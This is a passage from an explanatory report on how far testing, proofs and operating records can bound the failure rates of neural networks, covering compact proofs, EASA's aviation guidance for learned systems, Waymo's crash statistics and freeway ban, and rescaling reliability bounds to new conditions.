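| Run the model on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check sequences with at most three values | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also group the small numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without splitting off the average | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the model therefore made the proof about four million times shorter while lowering the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. Among proofs of similar length, those that relied on a more accurate description of the model tended to give tighter guarantees, and some short proofs without these refinements guaranteed an accuracy of almost zero.

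The result supports the sceptics' claim that understanding helps, but it also shows how far such proofs are from meeting the strictest requirements. A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows nearly one error in 20. If testers ran a model on 10,000 random inputs and found eight errors, they could claim an accuracy of at least 99.86% with 95% confidence. The proof's limit on the error rate is certain rather than statistical, but it is more than 30 times looser than the limit from testing.

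Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle compounding noise. Any explanation leaves out small irregularities in the weights, and a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs usually add up to about 0.1, but without information about the signs, a proof can only guarantee that the total is at most 1. When the researchers simplified each of the matrices behind the attention weights separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. Errors also have more opportunities to build up in a larger network with many layers.

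*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) cites two later studies that use compact proofs, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Jaburi and colleagues. It recommends the method mainly for judging explanations, since an accurate and simple explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof. Judging explanations this way does not require a bound tight enough for a safety case.

### Whether anyone can explain a large model

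Anthropic had long tried to explain its language models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proven difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the company's interpretability team has moved away from that goal towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. The team has made more progress on translating a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic uses monitors based on such tools but does not yet consider them reliable enough to be its main defence. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

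Other researchers are more optimistic. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in October 2026 that networks are much easier to read than most of the field had believed. From preliminary checks of the open language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important finding but doubts that it means interpretability will soon be solved.

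Even if the estimate is right, a proof needs much more. Engineers who know each neuron's main function still don't know how thousands of neurons combine, or how large the small departures from those functions can become. To write a proof like those of Gross and colleagues, they would have to assume the worst possible values for the remaining 10% of neurons and for every side effect of the other 90%. A partial explanation may be more useful for finding faults. If engineers discovered that the runway network relied on mown grass, they could test it on runways without mown grass, even if they could prove nothing about the rest of the network.

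### Accepting systems on their record

A common reply to the sceptics is that society already relies on many things nobody fully understands. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* gives the example of steam engines, which people used long before they understood the underlying mechanics. Licensing authorities let people drive after a short test, without examining their brains. Even for software, Littlewood and Strigini accept that a long enough record can demonstrate very high reliability. They cite US telephone switches that reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, before a large outage in January 1990.

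A higher failure rate may also be acceptable where the alternative is poor. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that a moderately reliable surgical robot could reduce risk if human surgeons often fail at the same task. In 2011 they wrote that society could set less strict requirements for some systems, at least at first, provided that it treats this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Engineers should not make that decision for society by overstating the technical evidence.

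A system can also become safer in service. Bishop's *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* starts from the sceptics' premise that testing before release cannot show a low enough failure rate for avionics. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, Bishop's statistical model shows that finding and repairing faults in service can greatly improve long-run safety, even if some repairs are imperfect and the fleet keeps operating. Suppose a fault causes a failure once in ten million hours and a fleet will operate for a billion hours. The fault would cause about 100 failures if left alone, but only one if engineers repaired it perfectly after the first failure. Repair in service helps most when the first failure is a near miss, and least when even one failure is intolerable.

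Understanding a system does not always produce sound claims about it, either. Strigini (2025) observes in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* that the expensive analyses behind claims that accidents will be extremely rare are often wrong. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting data on how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false. Without such data, an assessor has little basis for deciding how much confidence a proof or a design review should add.

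The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it looks, because a licensing authority has a record of millions of earlier drivers who passed similar tests. There is no comparable population of earlier networks for a new network, and the next version may differ from the last in ways nobody can describe. Human drivers also make many of their mistakes independently, while every car in a fleet may run the same network. If that network misreads a new kind of road marking, every car that encounters the marking could make the same mistake on the same day.

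## Aviation: what happened when regulators asked for a bound

In the 2024 edition of its guidance, Concept Paper Issue 02, the European aviation regulator EASA asks companies seeking approval for a trained network to bound how much worse it will perform in service than in development. EASA also acknowledges that learning theory rarely gives a bound tight enough to use for a large network. Companies therefore have to rely mainly on test data and on monitors around the network, and EASA does not yet accept networks in the most critical functions.

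### From the Daedalean reports to Issue 02

EASA developed its approach with Daedalean, the Zurich company behind the runway network, in two projects between July 2019 and May 2021. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes both. The first project examined how networks generalise and how to include them in a safety assessment, with visual landing guidance as its example. The second used a camera system for detecting other aircraft.

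The main product of the first project was the W-shaped process. Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V, going down from requirements to detailed design and back up through tests at each level. In the first dip of the W, engineers prepare the data, plan the training, train the network and verify it on test data. In the second, they convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

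Conversion can involve rounding the weights or simplifying the network in other ways, so a bound on the trained network's errors may not hold for the converted one. Cima and colleagues consider it a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after conversion. If the bound comes from testing, engineers can rerun the test set on the converted network, and Issue 02 calls for this.

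EASA's wording became more cautious between 2021 and 2024. Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback* (2021) quotes an early draft in which the main challenge was "providing guarantees" that a network trained on samples would perform adequately on new operational data. Issue 02 instead uses the phrase "an adequate level of confidence". It still includes a numerical requirement, Objective LM-04: "The applicant should provide quantifiable generalisation bounds." Under a later objective, LM-14, the applicant should verify these "anticipated generalisation bounds" on test data.

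### How loose the theory is for large networks

To explain LM-04, EASA gives a simplified version of the VC bound. If $D$ is the VC dimension, $n$ the number of training examples and $d$ the chance that the bound is false,

$$\text{gap} < \sqrt{\frac{D\ln(2n/D) + \ln(1/d)}{n}}.$$

EASA writes that for large models such as neural networks, the resulting bounds are "often too large without an unreasonable amount of training data". Under the formula, a network with a VC dimension of one million has a gap of 0.83 with a million training pictures, and reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 124 billion. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would need about 130 years to collect that many, even if successive pictures counted as independent.

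A bound this loose also makes LM-14 useless as a check. If the network gets 1% of its training pictures wrong and the bound on the gap is 0.83, the test would contradict the bound only if the network got more than 84% of the test pictures wrong, so a network that missed half the runways would pass.

EASA does not rule out sharper theoretical bounds in the future. For now, it points applicants to bounds from the testing phase, which don't depend on the model's complexity. These bounds require a large test set in addition to the training set.

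This substitute does not fit easily into EASA's sequence of objectives. LM-04 belongs to the preparation for training, when no test results exist. An applicant can still calculate the margin in advance, because for a held-out test it depends only on the number of examples and the confidence level. With 10,000 independent test pictures and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.012, and after the test the applicant adds the measured error to get the bound. But this leaves almost nothing to verify under LM-14, because the test that produces the bound cannot also check it independently. A second test set, preferably from other airports, could provide an independent check.

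Issue 02 also warns that engineers may need a new test set if they change the data or the training after a disappointing test. Cima and colleagues allow engineers to evaluate several models on the same test set, but only under careful control.

### From a bound to a safety margin

EASA wants applicants to turn the bound into a margin on the performance requirement. Suppose the safety assessment allows the network to miss 2% of runways. With a margin of 1.2 percentage points from 10,000 test pictures, the network may miss at most 0.8% of runways in the test. The training bound calculated earlier for a network compressed to 10,000 bits would require a margin of about 6 points, so even a network that made no errors in training could not meet the requirement.

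EASA anticipates this problem. If the margin is too large, the applicant can constrain the training further to get a stronger bound, or change the system so that the network's errors matter less. For example, software that combines many successive pictures may correct a brief error before it reaches the pilot.

EASA cautions applicants to take into account that the margin applies to an average. A network that misses 1% of runways overall may miss 10% in haze. In Issue 02, EASA therefore asks applicants to study where errors are high and to consider limiting operation there. It also asks them to cover every pair of operating parameters when they evaluate performance. Ten parameters divided into five ranges each give 1,125 such pairs of ranges, compared with almost ten million combinations of all ten. Testing pairs is feasible, but it could miss a fault that appears only when haze, low sun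 and a wet runway occur together.

EASA acknowledges in a footnote that relating probabilities in machine learning to aviation safety analyses is challenging and needs further investigation.

### The MLEAP project

EASA commissioned a two-year project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), to find practical ways of meeting objectives such as LM-04. Airbus Protect, LNE (a French testing laboratory) and Numalis (a software company) carried out the project with European Union funding. The final report, *Machine Learning Application Approval* (EASA, 2024), reviews methods for calculating generalisation bounds and examines three aviation tasks.

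One finding is that networks that score worse on some measures based on the size of their weights tend to do better on new data, so an engineer who chose the network with the best score could end up with a poorer one. Nagarajan and Kolter had found a similar mismatch. Such a bound can be true and still be a bad guide to which network to install.

The three tasks also show how much the usefulness of a bound depends on the target:

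- **Damage inspection.** A network looks for dents and lightning damage in pictures of aircraft, with a target accuracy of 95%. If it scored 97% on a test, about 400 independent pictures would be enough to support the target at 95% confidence, using the exact binomial calculation.
- **Air traffic control speech.** A network transcribes controllers' instructions, with a target of at most 10% word errors despite noise and different accents. Words from one speaker share an accent and often the same background noise, so a thousand words from one controller are much weaker evidence than a thousand words from a hundred controllers.
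- **Collision avoidance.** Networks have to reproduce the ACAS Xu lookup tables completely, which engineers can check entry by entry without a statistical bound.

Ordinary testing can therefore support moderate targets like the one for damage inspection, where the network assists a human inspector.

A test bound also requires test data that resemble the data in service, and MLEAP had more trouble with this condition. The consortium identified more than fifteen factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, and tried methods for measuring these properties, but none could isolate even a subset of the factors. The consortium considers the methods useful for organising an assessment but says they all need rigorous expert analysis. Experiments on numerical representations of speech did not yield helpful results. Replacing a theoretical bound with a test therefore removes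 the dependence on the network's complexity but relies on experts to judge whether the test data are representative.

### The runway flights in Florida

The FAA and Daedalean flight-tested the runway system in March 2021. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, report two flights with FAA researchers present, using a camera mounted on a Cessna 182. They count eighteen approaches in their summary but plot twenty in their appendix, eleven from the first flight and nine from the second. The flights included standard landings and attempts to test the system's robustness in difficult conditions.

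Balduzzi and colleagues conclude that the system performed well and that they understood its failures well. According to a Daedalean press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system identified both runways from its training and runways that were not in its training. Future Transport News' *Land Safely! Daedalean's Visual Landing System* (2021) presents a company video of eight of the landings, some labelled "trained runway" and others "untrained runway".

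These flights are good evidence that the system can find an unfamiliar runway, but they are too few to give a useful failure rate. Even if all eighteen approaches were independent and succeeded, the upper limit on the failure probability would be about 15% at 95% confidence. A single failed approach would raise it to about 24%.

The number of flights is also too small to measure a gap between familiar and unfamiliar runways. Suppose half the approaches, nine, were to each kind. Nine approaches without a failure would only bound the failure probability for that kind at about 28%. A system that failed on one unfamiliar approach in ten would still have a 39% chance of completing all nine, so it could have a perfect record on both kinds despite a large difference in failure rates.

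Pictures collected on the ground or in earlier flights can enlarge the sample. Under Issue 02, the training and test sets should have no data point in common, but a camera dataset can meet this condition and still show the same runways in both sets. The test then mostly measures performance on familiar runways. To bound performance on unfamiliar ones, engineers have to keep whole runways out of training. If the network found 100 such runways without a miss, they could claim that it would miss at most about 3% of similar runways, no matter how many pictures they had taken of each of the 100.

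Besides the evidence from the flights, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated generalisation guarantees from the mean and variance of the network's errors, and measured how long errors persist from one picture to the next. Persistence matters because a filter that averages successive pictures can remove a momentary error but not one that lasts several seconds. They describe their safety assessment as limited in scope but believe it contains all the elements of a complete one.

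### Evidence in place of theory

Since a network will sometimes be wrong, applicants also need ways to detect its errors in flight. EASA expects monitors that detect inputs outside the network's operational design domain, and a way for the system to continue safely when one occurs. It notes that monitoring is fairly simple for a few numerical inputs but much harder for images.

In *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) instead check whether the network's outputs agree with one another. Their network locates several known points on the runway, such as its corners, and gives a standard deviation for each coordinate. They train it so that these standard deviations match its actual errors. A network could match its errors on average by giving every coordinate the same large standard deviation, so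 they also check that the standard deviations are small.

The network may still be confidently wrong about a picture unlike its training data. To catch such errors, Valentin and colleagues adapted a method that satellite navigation receivers use to find a faulty satellite signal:

1. They calculate the aircraft position and orientation that best fit the points the network found.
2. They work out where the points should appear in the picture from that position.
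3. They compare these locations with the network's outputs and reject the outputs if the differences are too large for the stated uncertainties.

With four corners, the network supplies eight coordinates, while the aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns. This leaves two independent checks. If $r_i$ is the part of the disagreement in coordinate $i$ that no change of position or orientation can explain, and $\sigma_i$ is its stated standard deviation, the test is based on

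$$\sum_i \left(\frac{r_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2.$$

If the errors are independent and normally distributed with the stated standard deviations, this sum exceeds 6 for only about 5% of pictures. One badly placed corner can push it far higher, because the corners then don't match how the runway would look from any aircraft position.

On a dataset of runway images, the network gave accurate uncertainties and the check could detect and reject faulty outputs. The check cannot detect errors that are consistent with each other. If the network marked all four corners of a parallel runway of the same size, the corners would be consistent but the calculated position would be wrong. Detecting that error would require another source of position.

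Formal proofs play a smaller part. EASA considers them promising for showing robustness but notes that they currently appear limited to local evaluations, such as small changes to one picture. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test can show that a network is correct on every possible input. Their Safety Nets instead check every input in a table. However, LM-04 asks only for a limit on average performance, which a finite test can support, and EASA suggests using one. Christensen and colleagues' argument is stronger for the stability and robustness objectives, which are meant to cover the whole operational design domain.

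### Restrictions and unfinished rules

Aviation authorities grade the parts of an aircraft system from level A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept networks trained on labelled data only at level C or below. It limits unsupervised learning, which uses unlabelled data, to level D, partly because its generalisation bounds are even less mature. Engineers can sometimes assign a lower level to one part of a system if an independent part guards against its failure, but EASA does not allow this for items inside the component that contains the network.

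The ceiling at level C is consistent with what testing can show. Level C covers failures with major effects, such as a significant increase in the crew's workload, and for large aircraft the usual limit on these is one per 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that limit under the zero-failure rule would take about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a large test programme might achieve. Demonstrating the limit for catastrophic failures would take three billion. Christensen and colleagues report that researchers have shown learned systems to be compatible with conventional assurance up to level C in selected applications, including a classifier for runway signs.

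The FAA's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a learned system at level A, the highest level, whose function is similar to that of Daedalean's network.

EASA also excludes online learning. Applicants must confirm that their system cannot learn in service, and Issue 02 states that EASA will not at this stage accept applications for systems that can. A bound from testing therefore at least applies to the network used in flight.

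The guidance is still changing. On 3 June 2026, EASA published Proposed Issue 03, which extends it to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (systems built on explicit rules and logic) and advanced automation in which a human may not be present. EASA (2026) invited comments until 12 August and described the document as the last concept paper planned under its current AI roadmap.

Binding rules are further away. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it says responds to the European Union's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules of each aviation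 domain. EASA (2026) lists the first proposal but not the second in a summary of its work for a September 2026 conference.

The industry standard that would give applicants a more detailed method is also unfinished. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are developing it jointly as ED-324/ARP6983. Christensen and colleagues, who call it AS6983, still described it as forthcoming in August 2026.

EASA uses operating experience mainly to check the original claim. Before approval, applicants must choose which data to record in service and set target values, thresholds and evaluation periods. They then look for signs that safety margins are shrinking or that conditions no longer match the operational design domain. One method EASA anticipates is repeating the original safety analysis with data from service. The stated purpose is to confirm that the system still meets its safety objectives, not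 to justify a tighter bound. EASA does plan to revisit the restriction to level C and below once it has seen more of these systems in operation, so experience could still widen what it allows.

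## Driverless cars: how far operation can take the bound

The runway system's flights with the FAA in Florida produced about twenty approaches. Driverless taxis have covered more than 270 million miles, so they are a much better test of whether operation can supply enough evidence for a tight bound. That is already enough mileage to tightly bound the rate of injury crashes on city streets, but not the rate of deaths, and it gives little information about rare situations.

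### The miles required

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the zero-failure rule to American roads. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of human driving. Driverless cars would have to drive about $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})$, or 275 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the same test for injuries requires 3.9 million injury-free miles, which the fleet could drive in two months. A strong starting belief of the kind used in conservative Bayesian inference would lower these figures.

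It takes far more driving to show that a car is somewhat better than a human. Let $H$ be the human rate and $A$ the fraction by which the car's true rate is lower. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference at 95% confidence, the car needs about

$$n = \frac{1-A}{A^2H}\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2$$

miles, where 1.645 comes from the confidence level and 0.842 from the chance of success. Small improvements are hard to show because the expected difference in deaths grows in proportion to the mileage, while random variation grows with its square root. An improvement of 20% in the death rate takes 11 billion miles, and one of 5% takes 215 billion.

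| Claim at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than humans, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Failure rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than humans, if truly 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The formula relies on an approximation that needs about 30 failures, so it doesn't work for a car that rarely kills anyone. For a car with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, an exact calculation gives about 580 million miles.

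Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving before release. They also warned that their figures were optimistic, because they treated the rates of death and injury among human drivers as known and fixed. The death rate had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994, and the injury rate is uncertain because many injuries go unreported.

### Waymo's mileage and the deaths on record

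Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since collected this evidence in service. According to Waymo's safety data page, its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) puts the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet added about 50 million miles in three months. Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet would need more than two years to drive those 50 million miles.

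The total is close to 275 million miles, but at least two fatal crashes have involved Waymo's cars. In January 2025, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars in San Francisco that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died, Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*.

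Neither account suggests that the Waymo caused the death. But the human rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to count both deaths. Two deaths in 271.3 million miles give a measured rate of 0.74 per 100 million, with an upper limit of 2.3 at 95% confidence. That limit is about twice the human rate of 2013. To show that it matches human drivers, Waymo would have to reach about 580 million miles without a third death, which would take another 18 months at its pace in spring 2026. Even then, the comparison would be rough, because the human rate is national and Waymo's taxis mostly use city streets. Waymo acknowledges that it has too few miles to draw conclusions from deaths alone, and counts them together with serious injuries.

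### Comparing Waymo with human drivers

For less severe crashes, Waymo builds its human benchmark from police records and traffic mileage in the counties where it operates. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It then weights the human rate by where its own cars drive, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

Waymo divides the number of vehicles in crashes, not the number of crashes, by the miles driven. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo knows only its own car's mileage in such a collision, so the per-vehicle rate is the right one to compare with.

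On this basis, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, while the benchmark was 3.77. The counts below follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals are exact Poisson limits that treat the human rate as known.

| Type of crash | Waymo, approximate count | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
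| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Chance alone therefore cannot explain the difference, but the benchmark could be wrong. It includes an uncertain correction for the 32% of human injury crashes not reported to police, which raises the human rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. The airbag comparison uses no such correction and still gives a reduction of 82%. Empty taxis, which have nobody inside to injure, also don't skew the airbag comparison, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

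Time of day could matter too, since the main benchmark does not adjust for it. A separate Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, found that Waymo's cars drove proportionately more late at night, when the risk is higher. After adjusting for both time and place, the study estimated 82% fewer injury crashes, with an interval of 77% to 88%.

The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers read crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and counted the crashes they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 over about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

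The results for individual cities agree less well. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's weighting towards dense districts may also widen the gap. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small. Overall, there is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, but how much less depends on which crashes and which drivers one compares.

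In *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Jacobs points out that the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or distracted. A Waymo could beat that average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo has compared its cars with such a driver in simulations, but it cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. Jacobs also notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes.

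### What a pooled total supports

The 82% is an average over several software versions and five cities. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, objects that the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles (Sataua 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo replies that recent miles dominate the total because the fleet has grown, and that splitting the data would make each estimate less certain.

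Both points are correct, but a cumulative figure changes slowly when performance gets worse. If the injury crash rate had stayed at 0.67 and then doubled in April to June 2026, the reduction over the whole record would have fallen only from 82% to about 79%. An assessor interested in the current software should look at the latest months separately.

Waymo's fleet drives enough to bound the injury-crash rate of a single release. It covers about 4 million miles a week, so a release used by every car would reach 10 million miles in under three weeks. Seven injury crashes in that distance would put the upper limit at about 1.3 per million miles, a third of the human rate. To bring the upper limit for serious injuries down to the human rate, the release would need to drive about 14 million miles without one. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles, which would take about 16 months, and Waymo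 would probably have replaced the release by then. Any claim about deaths therefore has to rely on evidence from earlier versions.

The overall reduction in injury crashes also depends on the mix of cities. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but more than half of the injury crashes expected from human drivers, because its human crash rate is high. The reduction is smaller in Los Angeles, at 65%, so a company that moved most of its cars there from San Francisco would see its overall reduction fall, even if its cars drove as well as before in each city.

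The result for a single city can also rest on very little evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two over the same 8.6 million miles. With no such crashes, the upper limit on Waymo's rate at 95% confidence is 0.35 per million miles, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22.

### Release by city and road type

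Waymo widened its operations in stages, much like the licences that Tate and colleagues proposed for drones. According to IIHS, the public service started in Phoenix in 2020 and reached San Francisco in 2022. It reached Los Angeles in 2023, and Waymo began small-scale operations in Austin in 2024. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves the operational design domain. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Waymo Operational Design Domain Map* shows an enlarged area that the DMV approved in November 2025.

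Waymo offered driverless rides on city streets before it offered them on freeways. According to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025), it had tested on freeways in Phoenix since 2024. In November 2025 it began offering freeway trips in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the Bay Area, first to riders who had signed up to try new features. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) reports that a year later Waymo allowed freeway trips in five of its 13 operating areas.

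Waymo's engineers knew that success on city streets might not carry over to freeways. In Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*, software director Pierre Kreitmann warned that freeway collisions are more severe and that construction and police activity can differ there. Construction and police activity led to the ban a year later.

At least once, a Waymo also drove on a type of road it was not cleared for. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a car that entered a freeway in October 2025 because of a routing error and stopped in a lane with no shoulder. A car steering around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below, and two people in the truck complained of back pain. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways and crashes in which nothing touches its car, so this crash does not count towards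 the 82%.

### The freeway pause of November 2026

The first construction-zone failures came in spring 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

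Waymo stopped freeway trips and updated the software on all 3,871 affected vehicles by 29 June. It resumed freeway driving on 25 June and brought riders back gradually from late July. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets. Waymo says the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions.

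Nobody could have detected this problem from the 82% figure, which excludes freeways and counts only crashes. The cars had entered places where a crash was likely but had not yet crashed, so these entries would have added nothing to the injury count even if Waymo had included freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* lists other situations the cars handled poorly, including flooded streets and stopped school buses, which a low average crash rate could also hide.

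The thirteen failures in April and May were also not independent. They happened on only three days, probably because cars running the same software met the same closures.

Waymo's data page does not include a limit that the company committed to in advance. Waymo does publish its benchmarks and methods before it uses them, which makes it harder to choose a flattering comparison afterwards. It also describes acceptance criteria that each software release must meet, but the page gives no numbers for them. The 82% therefore measures past performance, and outsiders cannot use it to check whether the cars stayed within a limit set before release.

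A useful limit for freeways would cap the share of closures that the cars enter, since entries per mile would depend on how much construction there was. Under the zero-failure rule, the cars would have to encounter about 3,000 independent closures without entering any to show that they enter at most one in 1,000. The DMV has asked for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, but its public statement sets no failure rate for lifting the ban.

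## Whether a bound survives changes in conditions or in the system

Waymo's record on city streets gave little indication of how its cars would handle construction closures on freeways. A bound holds only for the mix of situations and the version of the system that engineers tested. They can sometimes extend it to a new mix or a new version by loosening it by an amount they can calculate.

### Rescaling for a new mix of situations

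Suppose situation $i$ makes up a share $q_i$ of the tests and a share $q'_i$ of later use, and the system fails in it with probability $f_i$. If no situation becomes more than $W$ times as common, then

$$\sum_i q'_i f_i \le W \sum_i q_i f_i,$$

so the failure probability rises at most $W$-fold. If night driving goes from 2% of tests to 20% of use, $W$ is 10 and a limit of 0.001 becomes 0.01. The failure probability rises this much only if every failure happens at night. A car that fails on 5% of night drives and never by day has a failure probability of 0.001 in the tests and 0.01 in use.

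More night tests can restore the limit. If it came from 3,000 failure-free drives, only 60 of them were at night. With $n_i$ failure-free tests in each situation, a clean record rules out, at 95% confidence, any failure probabilities for which $\sum_i n_i f_i$ exceeds about 3. The limit in use is therefore about

$$3 \times \max_i \frac{q'_i}{n_i}.$$

Another 540 night drives without a failure would bring the night total to 600 and the limit back to 0.001.

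This calculation assumes that the failure probability within each situation stays the same. If night driving is harder on unlit country roads than in a city, "night" is too broad a category. People also change how they use a system. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of the GBU-12 laser-guided bomb, which was designed for static targets such as buildings but which crews later used against moving vehicles.

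Rescaling a bound can't cover a situation that never occurred in the tests, because $W$ is then infinite. Without other evidence, an assessor has to assume the system always fails there. If snow is missing from the tests and makes up 1% of use, a bound of 0.001 rises to about 0.011. Engineers can test in snow or keep the system out of it, but reweighting the existing data won't help.

### Rescaling by how often code runs

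Bishop, in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, worked out a version of this for conventional software in 2002. It starts from a bound for software that engineers repair whenever it fails. Suppose a fault causes a failure on a fraction $\lambda$ of tests. The chance that it survives $T$ tests and then causes a failure on the next is $\lambda(1-\lambda)^T$. As in confidence bootstrapping, the worst value is an intermediate one, here $1/(T+1)$. The chance is then still below $1/(eT)$, where $e$ is about 2.718. With $N$ faults, the chance of failure on the next test is below

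$$\frac{N}{eT}.$$

For a program with 12 faults, this is about 0.00044 after 10,000 tests.

To rescale the bound, Bishop divides the program into segments, each of which runs from start to finish without branching. If segment $j$ has $L_j$ of the program's $L$ lines and runs $q_j$ times per test and $q'_j$ times per use, the bound grows by a factor of

$$S = \sum_j \frac{L_j}{L}\cdot\frac{q'_j}{q_j}.$$

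Suppose a program has a main segment and two branches, all of equal length. If the tests send 99% of runs down one branch and real use splits them evenly, the rarely tested branch runs 50 times as often as it did in the tests, and $S$ is 17. If the tests split runs evenly and real use splits them 99 to 1, $S$ is exactly 1, because the extra exposure in one branch cancels the reduced exposure in the other.

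Bishop tried this on a program that calculates a nuclear reactor's power and decides whether to shut it down. The program ran 10,000 times with each of three kinds of random input: values spread evenly over the range, mostly central values and mostly extreme values. The factors by which the bound would grow are:

| Inputs in testing | Even inputs in use | Mostly extreme inputs in use | Mostly central inputs in use |
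|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.90 |
| Mostly extreme | 3.20 | 1.00 | 6.17 |
| Mostly central | 115 | 346 | 1.00 |

Much of the program checks for values near the edge of the range, and central inputs rarely reach that code. Six reachable segments never ran. Bishop assumes that any fault in these segments would cause a failure every time the segment runs.

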